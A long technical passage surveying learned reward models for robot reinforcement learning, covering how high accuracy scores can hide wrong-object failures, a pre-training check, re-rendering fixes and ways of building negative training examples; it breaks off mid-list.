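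On the physical robot, the gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups was 14.2 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. These trials give weaker evidence that success improved, because the interval for Robometer's gain over the initial policy includes zero. In simulation, the improvement in success had concealed the increase in wrong-object failures.

### How a high accuracy score hides the error

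Robometer looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone, Robometer's AUROC was only 0.539.

The two figures are compatible because the overall AUROC is a weighted average over the types of failure:

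AUROC(all failures) = λ · AUROC(wrong object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures were wrong-object failures, so λ = 0.17. Robometer scored 0.914 against the other failures:

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In the experiment that began with the second policy, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes. The AUROC for separating successes from these failures was 0.372, below chance, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

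To find out why Robometer confused the drawers, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for successful drawer openings fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. But with an instruction to open the top drawer, it scored videos of the robot opening the middle drawer higher (0.75 on average) than videos of it opening the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher. Changing the instruction is therefore a useful test of a reward model only if the new instruction names another object that the robot could handle in the same way.

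The researchers also tried subtracting the score for the top-drawer instruction from the score for the correct one. This made the ranking worse, because successful attempts scored higher under the top-drawer instruction than under the correct one.

### A prediction before training

The reweighting formula needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so it can make a prediction before training begins. Luo and colleagues turned it into a check. An engineer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. The check flags the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

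For the drawer task, the researchers assumed that a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. Wrong-object failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 across all attempts, so the check flagged Robometer. Scoring successes slightly higher, at 0.64 on average, gave no protection.

They tested the idea more severely with a second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position and largely ignored its colour. Swapping the cubes therefore usually changed which one it stacked, so wrong-object stacks mainly replaced correct ones. Robometer's scores also depended on position, and were higher for stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions.

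In the first arrangement, the target stood in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second. Robometer's scores averaged 0.55 for correct stacks and 0.67 for wrong ones, so the researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase. Swapping the cubes in the second arrangement reversed the prediction. In the third, the target was back in the first position, but training alternated between the nearly red decoy and a blue one. Robometer gave blue stacks much lower scores, and the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, so the researchers predicted that it would learn to choose the target's position with either decoy.

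| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, nearly red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, nearly red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, nearly red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Success also rose to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third. When training used a reward for true success instead of Robometer, it removed wrong-object stacks even in the first arrangement.

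The stacking results also show that the check requires knowing which attempts can replace each other, as well as how they score. In the second arrangement, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, and the average over all attempts was 0.34. If the researchers had applied the drawer task's rule to these scores, they would have wrongly predicted an increase. They avoided this error because they had studied how the policy chose a cube.

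The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. The studies are not independent, since several used the same initial policy, and they cover only two tasks. The check required only 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, labelled by a simulator or by a person watching the videos. But someone has to think of the type of failure beforehand, and the initial policy must already produce it often enough to measure, so the check misses failures that first appear during training.

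The formula also predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. It only approximates the PPO runs, because they limited how far each update could move the policy and could create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. For Robometer on the main drawer task, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs, including three later repetitions. For a reward from a classifier trained on the simulator's success labels, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points.

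For a closer test, the researchers used a simpler training method in which they froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sequences of noise. In the drawer task, the formula gives the selector's best policy exactly, apart from errors in estimating the scores. Across 26 combinations of training run and decoy, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In some of these runs, optimization was strong and wrong-object failures had the highest scores. In one of them, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

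Stopping earlier would not have solved the problem in the PPO runs. From the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 iterations, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success rose over the same period, so stopping early would also have given up much of the benefit.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues found a way to change a reward that fails the check without using labels or retraining the reward model. After each simulated attempt, they restored the stored state for each of the eight frames, moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the altered images. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, the new images showed that drawer in its original position, so the robot received little credit for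 moving it.

This change lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the initial policy's drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, similar to the effect of training with the simulator's reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased wrong-object stacks to 69%, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, drawer policies trained with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained with the original Robometer reward.

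Two controls show which part of the procedure mattered. In the first, the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. In the second, they kept Robometer's score only if no unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. Training with that rule reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer.

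Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore past states, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot. It also corrects only the credit that comes from moving unnamed objects. It would not correct the reward for the robot holding a cup over the sink, because the instruction names the cup and the cup would stay where it is. It could also cause problems in tasks where the robot must first clear an obstacle, since it would put an unnamed obstacle back in the way.

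A success classifier is an alternative where labels are available. The researchers trained one on 384 labelled drawer attempts and used it to tune the second initial policy. Success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit to the classifier.

### When accuracy predicts success

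The drawer experiment suggests that a reward model's accuracy does little to predict the results of training with it. Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with RoboReward. They used three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation problems, and started from a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. They trained a vision-language model to score whole episodes from 1 to 5 for progress and saved copies at several stages of its training. For each copy, and for the model before this training, they measured the mean absolute error on new episodes and then used it to tune the policy.

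Models with lower error produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation is probably this strong partly because the models ranged from one with no training on the task to one that had finished training. A relationship is easier to detect across such a range than among several good models. The new episodes also came from the same simulated tasks as the training data.

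Results on a real robot were consistent with this. The researchers tuned a policy to place a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer, and ran 20 test trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Error on the RoboReward benchmark | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | – | 75% | 90% |

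The more accurate of the two models produced better policies on both tasks, although two models are too few to show how closely accuracy and success are related. Liang and colleagues also found that versions of Robometer with better offline scores trained policies faster on two simulated tasks.

In the Robomimic experiment, learned progress scores also trained policies better than a learned yes-or-no reward. Partial credit was probably less dangerous here because the policy had already learned from demonstrations and received its score only once, at the end of the episode. Lee and colleagues conclude that progress is easier to learn as a reward than success. Progress scores may also work better because individual mistakes distort the reward less. Misjudging an episode by one level on a five-point scale changes the reward by a quarter of its range, whereas a wrong yes-or-no answer changes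 it by the full range.

Unless a learned reward is perfectly accurate, it can still be unsafe under some conditions, however high its average accuracy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one.

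Another invented example shows that tuning against a reward model with a low average error can still produce a policy that mostly fails. Before tuning, the policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, fails in an ordinary way in 79% and fails in an unusual way in 1%. The learned reward is 0.9 for success, 0 for ordinary failure and 1 for the unusual failure, while the true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The mean absolute error over these attempts is only 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.03. At β = 0.5, the best policy succeeds in 58% of attempts and fails in the unusual way in fewer than 4%. At β = 0.02, it fails in the unusual way in 88%. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the stronger optimization at the lower β.

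The reward model's accuracy can also decline as the policy trains, because the policy starts to produce attempts unlike those used in the test. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with a small problem in which a policy chooses a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks. A small network learned to rank points accurately in the region where the initial policy usually chose them. As training moved the policy elsewhere, the rankings became less accurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

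Selecting among a fixed policy's outputs avoids this drift. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for language reward models, reports that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts its best-of-N results. When the reward model is used to train the policy instead, the results also depend on whether the two were built from the same model family.

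### Errors that do no harm

Average accuracy can also make a reward model look worse than it is, by counting errors that have no effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which errors matter when a policy-gradient method trains a language model. In their simplest case, the model chooses one of a fixed set of answers, and each answer y has an adjustable score, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

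π(y) · (r̂(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and V is the policy's current average reward.

Under this formula, two kinds of reward error are harmless. First, if a wrong answer's reward is incorrect but still below the initial policy's average reward, training still lowers the answer's logit. For example, a reward model that gives one useless answer 0.1 and another 0.2 may have ranked them wrongly, but if the policy averages 0.4, training discourages both. Second, an incorrect reward has little effect if the initial policy almost never gives the answer, because the factor π(y) is then tiny. The proof of this second result covers a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer must be.

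An error in the reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common at first, its logit rises faster than the best answer's, and the policy can concentrate on it almost completely. Progress then stalls, as it did for the robot that had stopped letting go of the cup. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this and lets the policy move directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

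The theorem assumes that the answers share no features, so the model learns nothing about one answer from training on another. When the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the model learn the best one. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, which leaves out the noise of real training.

An experiment on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, tested one consequence. Each prompt included two formatting rules, and an answer was correct only if it followed both. One reward gave 0.5 for each rule followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one rule much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier rule from partial credit, while it learned both with the stricter reward. With some unequal pairs, though, the model learned both rules quickly from partial credit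 and failed with the stricter reward. When the two rules were about equally easy at the start, both rewards usually worked.

### Why the studies reach different answers

In the theories from both robotics and language models, an outcome's initial effect on training depends on whether its reward is above the average for the policy being trained. Luo and colleagues use this threshold to find failures that will grow, and Shang and colleagues use it to find errors that can be ignored. The same reward model can therefore be safe for one policy and harmful for another. If a wrong drawer scores 0.6, training initially pushes a policy that averages 0.3 toward it, but not one that averages 0.7.

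Under the KL penalty, the best policy always shifts the balance towards the higher-scoring outcome, however rare it was at first, but a policy-gradient method can temporarily do the opposite. Suppose the robot in the first invented example opened the right drawer in only 5% of attempts and the wrong one in 40%, with the same scores as before. The average score would be 0.43. If each outcome is treated as a single answer in Shang and colleagues' formula, the logit for the right drawer would rise at a rate of 0.05 · 0.37 = 0.019 and the logit for the wrong drawer at 0.40 · 0.27 = 0.108, almost six times as fast. So the reweighting formula may overestimate success when a high-scoring failure is much more common than success.

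This helps explain why accuracy predicted success so well in Robomimic and so poorly elsewhere. As a reward model goes from untrained to fully trained, it probably improves on many kinds of episode, including those that matter to the policy. Once several models are good, the remaining differences between them may lie in outcomes that a policy never produces or that training would discourage anyway. Shang and colleagues compared 13 finished reward models by using each to train four language models. They measured improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted improvement only weakly. Accuracy usually predicted it better when mistakes among answers that scored below the policy's average were ignored, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on the general-purpose RewardBench 2 predicted improvement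 much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

A reward model that ranks answers correctly can also be of little use if its scores are too close together. *RewardBench 2* cites work by Razin and colleagues (2025) showing that training depends not only on a reward model's accuracy but also on how much its scores vary across a policy's answers. The reweighting formula implies something similar, since halving every difference between scores has the same effect as doubling β.

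The correlation in Robomimic concerns success rates, and Robometer also raised the drawer policy's success rate. An engineer who wants to raise success might reasonably rely on held-out accuracy when choosing a reward model, but one who needs to know what the robot will do when it fails needs scores for each type of failure. In the five drawer runs that trained only the selector with Robometer, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in those failures, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. With only five runs, the exact figures are uncertain.

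## Adding failures and near misses to the reward model's training data

A reward model can learn to give the wrong drawer a low score only if its training data include examples that should score low. Most robot datasets contain few such examples, because engineers recorded them to teach robots by imitation and kept the attempts that worked. For example, Lee and colleagues drew on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, to train RoboReward, and every original video they took from it earned the top score. Mistakes are rare even when researchers search demonstrations for them. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,953 demonstrations of a robot handling parcels and found 18 errors, which took up 461 of more than 580,000 frames.

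A reward model trained mostly on successful recordings can fit almost every label by giving a high score to any video that looks competent. Engineers can correct this before policy training begins, either by turning successful recordings into negative examples or by recording failures.

### Successful videos with the wrong instruction

The easiest negative example to make is an existing video paired with the wrong instruction. For example, an engineer can take a video of a robot putting a cup in the sink and change the instruction to "fold the towel". Robometer's training includes such pairs, with a progress target of 0 for every frame. These pairs cover states that achieve some other goal, and they stop the model from ignoring the instruction.

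But an instruction picked at random usually belongs to a different scene. Suppose only 1 in 100 mismatched instructions names another object the robot could have moved in the same video. A model that only checks whether the named object is in view gets the other 99 right. The remaining one adds little to the average loss, so training does little to make the model check which object moved. This may be why, in Luo and colleagues' tests, Robometer gave drawer videos almost no reward for "pick up the cup" but confused one drawer with another.

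The target of 0 can also be wrong. A robot that puts a cup in the sink has also completed the task "pick up the cup", so this pair would teach the model to give no reward for a success.

Lee and colleagues reduce both problems by fitting the new instruction to the video, which they call counterfactual relabelling. A vision-language model first describes the video in detail. A language model then proposes instructions for which the same video would deserve a lower score, and a final check discards pairs of video and instruction whose score doesn't fit a written rubric. The rubric runs from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a perfect result). A score of 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement, and 4 means that one minor requirement is missing. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" counts as a partial success because the robot moved the pepper,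 while "clean the pot on the stove" counts as a failure.

Relabelling covers wrong destinations and half-fulfilled instructions, but not failures of execution, such as a cup slipping out of the gripper or a drawer jamming. Those are missing because the robot does something competently in every one of these videos.

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score a short sequence of actions, given the instruction and the robot's current observations. To make negative examples, the method replaces either the instruction or the actions with others from the dataset, and keeps only replacements whose similarity to the original falls within a set range. This range excludes replacements that are so different that they would be too easy to reject, as well as those so similar that they might not be mismatches.

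When they replace both at once, the new actions may well suit the new instruction. They therefore leave these pairs unlabelled and use positive-unlabelled learning, which treats them as a mixture of matches and mismatches. If a share m of the mixture consists of matches, the part of the loss that comes from real mismatches is approximately

(loss from calling the whole mixture negative) − m · (loss from calling known matches negative)

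The training objective uses this estimate but never lets it fall below zero.

Kondoh and colleagues used the reward to train policies on recorded demonstrations, then tested them on altered versions of familiar simulated tasks. The table shows average success over four groups of tasks in which the instruction was changed to specify a different task. Imitation alone reached 24.8%.

| Training data for the reward model | Success on changed tasks |
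|---|---|
| No mismatched pairs | 31.3% |
| Mismatched pairs as negatives | 31.8% |
| The same, plus a term that discourages overconfident scores | 35.8% |
| The same, plus the ambiguous pairs as unlabelled examples | 40.5% |

Adding the negatives alone made almost no difference. Most of the gain came with the steps that allow for doubt about the labels. Each figure is based on about 400 trials, so the changes at individual steps could be due to chance, but the overall nine-point rise probably isn't. When the objects had moved but the task was the same, the success rate was 37.5% both without mismatched pairs and with all three additions. This suggests that these negatives mainly help a policy follow instructions.

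### Cutting successful videos short

Lee and colleagues turned videos of successful attempts into examples of unfinished ones by cutting them at fixed fractions of their length. They kept the instruction and gave each clip a lower score, then used the same kind of check as before to remove clips whose score didn't fit the rubric.

Clips cover the states on the way to the goal. If a cut falls just before the robot lets go of the cup, the training data includes the near miss that the model needs to recognise. However, that clip could reasonably score a 4 under the rubric. The model would then learn to rank the held cup below the delivered one but still give it a large off-goal reward. Clips also miss every state that a successful robot never visits, such as a cup on the floor.

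Lee and colleagues combined these artificial negatives with RoboArena, a dataset of real policy attempts that human evaluators had scored. They then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a public vision-language model, on 45,072 examples to score whole videos from 1 to 5. For each size, they kept the version with the lowest mean absolute error on separate validation data. On their benchmark, this training cut the larger model's error from 0.892 to 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models they compared.

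They also trained the smaller model without some of the negatives. The first row below shows the same model before any of this training.

| Training data for the smaller model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on real policy attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

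Training without artificial negatives made the model worse on the benchmark as a whole than it was before, even though RoboArena supplied some real failures. The model had presumably learned from thousands of demonstrations with the top score to predict success for any robot outside RoboArena.

In the last column, which covers real policy attempts, the artificial negatives brought no improvement. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures are valuable but come from only one type of robot, so the model needs artificial negatives to cope with others. They may be right, but the benchmark can't confirm it. People checked the labels of its low-scoring examples from other robots, but those examples were made with the same relabelling and clipping procedures as the training data. A model could score better on them by learning what relabelled and clipped videos look like.

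### Playing successful videos backwards

Relabelling and clipping don't provide examples of a robot undoing its progress, so Robometer's training uses a technique from ReWiND, an earlier reward model. The technique plays part of a successful video forwards and then backwards, lowering the target as the video reverses. If the video plays forwards to frame 90 of 100 and then back to frame 60, the target rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6.

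Rewound videos show a robot undoing its own work by retracing its path. Wang and colleagues object, as *ProgressFlip* does, that reversed motion can be physically impossible and may not resemble real mistakes or recoveries.

Their alternative is to label real errors frame by frame. During an error, the progress target falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. It then climbs to the value set for the end of that stage of the task. If progress has risen by 0.01 per frame to 0.5 when the robot drops the cup, and the error lasts 20 frames, the target falls to 0.3. This labeling prevents the model from treating recovery time as progress, but the size of the drop is a convention based on how long the error lasts, not on how much work the robot has to repeat. Every episode in the dataset also ends in success, so the training data includes recoveries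 but no final failures.

### How Robometer uses failures that have no score

Real failures are hard to label with a progress score, because progress may rise and fall several times. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, avoid the problem by asking only which of two attempts is better. They assembled more than a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot, including failed attempts. Each training example consists of an instruction and two videos of eight frames, and the model, also built on Qwen3-VL, minimizes

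loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

The progress loss divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins and compares the predicted score for each frame of the first video with its target. The success loss teaches the model to label the last frame of a demonstration 1 and the earlier frames 0. The preference loss teaches it to pick the video that better fulfils the instruction. The model can therefore learn from a failed attempt that has no score when that attempt is paired with a successful one at the same task.

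Robometer predicts the preference with a separate output of the network, whereas the Bradley–Terry model computes it from the difference between two rewards. Training on an unscored failure can therefore lower the reward for that failure's frames only indirectly, through the layers that the outputs share.

Liang and colleagues tested this on attempts recorded in unfamiliar scenes. They measured the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, and the agreement between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking. Both measures run from −1 to 1. The last column gives the average difference in final score between successful and failed attempts at the same task.

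| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Testing only on successful videos would have shown almost no difference between these models, but the model trained only on progress gave failures nearly the same final score as successes. Adding comparisons built from mismatched and rewound videos corrected much of this problem, and adding real failures corrected more. Failures still ended on average only 0.32 below successes, so a policy could collect considerable reward without finishing the task. Some of that reward is fair, because some failed attempts complete most of the task.

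In simulation, policies also learned faster with the reward model trained on failures than with the versions trained without them, on two tasks that were not in the reward models' training data.

Robometer also ranked attempts better than RoboReward. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 for ranking, Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data scored 0.55, and the full Robometer scored 0.64, so the additional data seem to matter at least as much as the method.

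The difference was larger in policy training on a real robot, where RoboReward often gave its maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. Besides the simple task described earlier, Liang and colleagues tried a two-stage task in which the reward model also determined when the second stage began. Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Part of this gap may be because Lee and colleagues had trained RoboReward to score complete episodes, whereas here it also had to detect success during an episode. Still, RoboReward made this error even though its training had included many videos with mismatched instructions. Robometer was also trained on mismatched pairs, yet it rewarded the wrong drawer.

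### Near misses that an operator stages

For a single task, an operator can act out the mistakes a classifier is likely to make. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm on four precise assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its socket on a computer motherboard. Before training each policy, they had an operator record short runs and hold down a button whenever the task was complete. Frames with the button pressed, about 1,500 per task, became positive examples, and the other 3,000 or so became negatives.

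The operator deliberately included hard negatives, such as a part that was only halfway in, a part that sat at an angle and a memory module touching the wrong slot. A small image classifier learned from these frames, and the robot received a reward of 1 whenever the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.85. This method covers only the near misses that the operator can foresee. Many of the 3,000 negatives are neighbouring frames from the same run, so the set contains far fewer distinct situations.

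The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on each task. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the hard negatives with reducing false positives, but they didn't train a classifier without hard negatives for comparison. The methods they compared differed in how the operator guided the robot and how the controller moved it, so the results don't show which negatives the classifier needed. The operator also intervened whenever the policy went wrong during training, which would have given the policy fewer chances to learn behavior that the classifier mistook for success.

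### Failures with detailed labels

Acting out failures by hand doesn't scale to dozens of tasks. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 124,354 attempts by an existing robot policy, π0.5, at 85 tasks in two simulators. About 69% of them failed. The failures include missed grasps, lost objects, repeated attempts and other mistakes that edited successes don't contain. But they all come from one policy, and a policy in training may make different mistakes.

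For 29,500 attempts, the researchers recorded when each failure occurred, what went wrong, which condition remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. The labeling scheme has 36 types of failure and 15 types of unmet condition. A general-purpose AI model drafted the labels, and people corrected those that further checks flagged. In a test, the draft labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

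Zhao and colleagues also replaced elapsed time with a count of completed steps. If a task has P phases, progress is

progress = (1 / P) · Σ (steps in the phase that are complete and still valid / steps in the phase)

Waiting or retrying adds no progress, and a step stops counting if the robot undoes it. In one recording, progress falls from 1 to 0 when a microphone drops after a handover.

Their reward model learns to predict progress, final success and the failure labels together. During policy training, the robot's reward is the change in predicted progress, plus the predicted success at the end, minus a small penalty for each type of predicted failure. Each penalty is at most 0.025 and applies once per episode. The researchers tuned a policy with different rewards on five simulated tasks and tested each resulting policy in 100 scenes per task.

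| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0% |
| The simulator's true success signal | 40.8% |
| Predicted success only | 38.6% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| Predicted progress and success, minus failure penalties | 50.6% |

The model behind the third row learned from 118,354 labelled attempts and separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. It hardly improved the policy, but neither did the true success signal, so false positives were probably not the obstacle. The failure penalties may have helped because they gave the policy feedback on its mistakes during an attempt, when a success signal provides none. The evidence for this is thin, since the researchers used one random seed for policy training, and two of the five tasks account for about four fifths of the gain over the true signal.

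The recordings are also a hard test for models trained on other data. RoboReward's larger model had an AUROC of 0.518, close to chance, and Robometer's was 0.748. Both were at a disadvantage because they had to judge unfamiliar simulated scenes, while Zhao and colleagues' model had trained on other attempts at the same tasks.

### Which failures are worth collecting

Engineers with a limited budget have to choose among these sources. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four of them on a real robot arm in five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting a roll of tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring out a cup and stacking cups.

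| Source | How the researchers obtained the failures | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by hand | An operator moves the arm through a failure, and the robot repeats it on camera | 5 |
| Policy attempts | The existing policy π0 tries the task | 20 |
| Human video | A person acts out failures without the robot | 20 |
| Simulation | A program introduces faults into a success in a simulated copy of the scene | 30 |

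Guidance by hand takes the most work per recording and simulation the least. The simulated faults include leaving the gripper open, stopping halfway, letting go early and placing the object off target. Each recording has a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A program scored the simulated recordings by counting milestones, and people scored the rest. For a failed attempt, the score applies only to the last frame.

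The researchers adapted a separate copy of Robometer to each source by training a small set of added weights. They tested the copies on 250 attempts by two other policies, with 50 attempts per task. They then used the original Robometer and the four adapted versions to improve π0 on three of the tasks. The training method left π0 unchanged and learned which random noise to feed into it to get better actions. The reward combined Robometer's progress score with a score based on a person's judgment of success, which was −1 at every step and 0 when the episode ended in success.

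Policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded in 40% of trials on average, and those trained with the adapted versions succeeded in 60% to 73.3%. Guidance by hand gave the highest average. With the original Robometer, policies took off the lid in 80% of trials but poured successfully in only 35%. The original Robometer's score for one failed pour, which deserved 0.4, rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved.

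On cup stacking, training with the original Robometer reduced success from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the model predicted progress of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. The person judged success correctly throughout, but that did not protect the policy from the misleading progress score. If the researchers simply added the two parts of the reward, no step before success could earn more than 0, and finishing quickly would still have been the best policy. The problem would then be that the robot failed to learn that policy. For example, it might have avoided attempts that risked disturbing the existing stack.

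Much of the average gain also comes from this collapse. If the original Robometer had left the cup-stacking policy unchanged, its average would have been 53%, not far below that of the weakest adapted version.

The samples are too small to rank the four sources. Each policy had 20 trials per task, so each average covers 60 trials. The difference between the best and worst adapted versions is 13 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 30, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The experiment also doesn't prove that the failures caused the improvement. All four adapted versions also trained on successful demonstrations of the same tasks, and no version was adapted to those successes alone, so some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the scenes.

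More failures did not always help. With five recordings per task from each source, hand-guided recordings gave the best results in the test on 250 attempts, and Robometer ranked attempts better after training on human video than on π0's own failures. Ten policy attempts per task worked as well as five hand-guided recordings, but 20 made Robometer worse than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task and did harm at 25 to 30, while the amount of human video made little difference. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so the damage may have come from too many training steps rather than too many failures.

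With five simulated recordings per task, scenes without textures worked as well as realistic ones, but with ten, only the realistic ones brought an improvement. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also gave GPT-4o five scored examples from each source in its prompt, without training it, and its judgments barely changed.

Scores on the 250 attempts did not reliably predict which reward would train the best policy. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, success after training correlated at 0.40 with the ranking score and 0.24 with the score for detecting success, and neither correlation is statistically significant. With so few combinations, the true correlation with the ranking score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76. The top of that range is close to the 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found in Robomimic.

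How the researchers chose reward models may also have weakened the correlation. For each source, they used the amount of data and the random seed that scored best on the same 250 attempts, so the poor versions were never tried on the robot. Only the original Robometer on cup stacking scored badly both before and after policy training. Testing rewards before policy training can therefore catch a badly broken one, even if it can't choose between several decent ones.

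### The right action on the wrong object

A robot that opens the wrong drawer makes nearly all the right movements, and most of the negative examples described so far would not teach a reward model to penalize this mistake. A random mismatched instruction usually names something that isn't in the scene. Clipped and rewound videos always show the correct object. The simulated faults in *The Right Kind of Wrong* change the grip, timing or position, but the robot still handles the correct object.

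Engineers could make the missing negatives from successful recordings. In a scene with both a cup and a bowl, they would record one video of the robot putting the cup in the sink and another of it putting the bowl there. Each successful video can then be labelled a failure under the other video's instruction. Both objects are in view each time, so the model can fit the labels only if its output depends on which one moved. RoboReward's relabelling may already produce some pairs like this, though evidently not enough to prevent the errors that Liang and colleagues saw.

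Such pairs could backfire where the objects look the same on camera. If two identical cups stand close together, nearly identical images will have opposite labels, and the model may learn to give both a middling score. It would then fail to reward real successes as well.

Several experiments come close to testing this idea. The negatives in *PAKT* include a memory module at the wrong slot, but no classifier was trained without them for comparison. "Wrong manipulated object" is one of the 36 failure types in *RoboFailAtlas*, but Zhao and colleagues tested the penalties for all types together. Kondoh and colleagues chose mismatches that resembled the original and saw better results on changed tasks, but these mismatches could differ in the object, the destination or the action. Luo and colleagues' success classifier, trained on labelled drawer attempts, raised success without increasing wrong-drawer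 failures, but it differed from Robometer in much more than its negatives.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of wrong-object negatives. To test it directly, researchers could adapt two copies of Robometer with the same number of added negatives, using random mismatches for one and swapped objects from the same scene for the other. They would then use each copy to tune the same policy in a scene with a decoy and count how often the robot chose the decoy.

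## Using the policy's own states as negative examples

If a classifier wrongly labels a state as a success, the error does no harm until the policy reaches that state. Engineers who prepare negative examples in advance have to guess which misclassified states the policy will reach. Alternatively, they can label the states the policy visits as failures and keep retraining the classifier while the policy trains.

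### The training loop

The engineer begins with examples of the finished task, such as photographs of cups in sinks. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The robot follows its current policy for an episode.
2. The program stores the states that the robot visited, along with the goal.
3. The classifier trains on a batch of success examples, labelled 1, and a batch of stored states, labelled 0.
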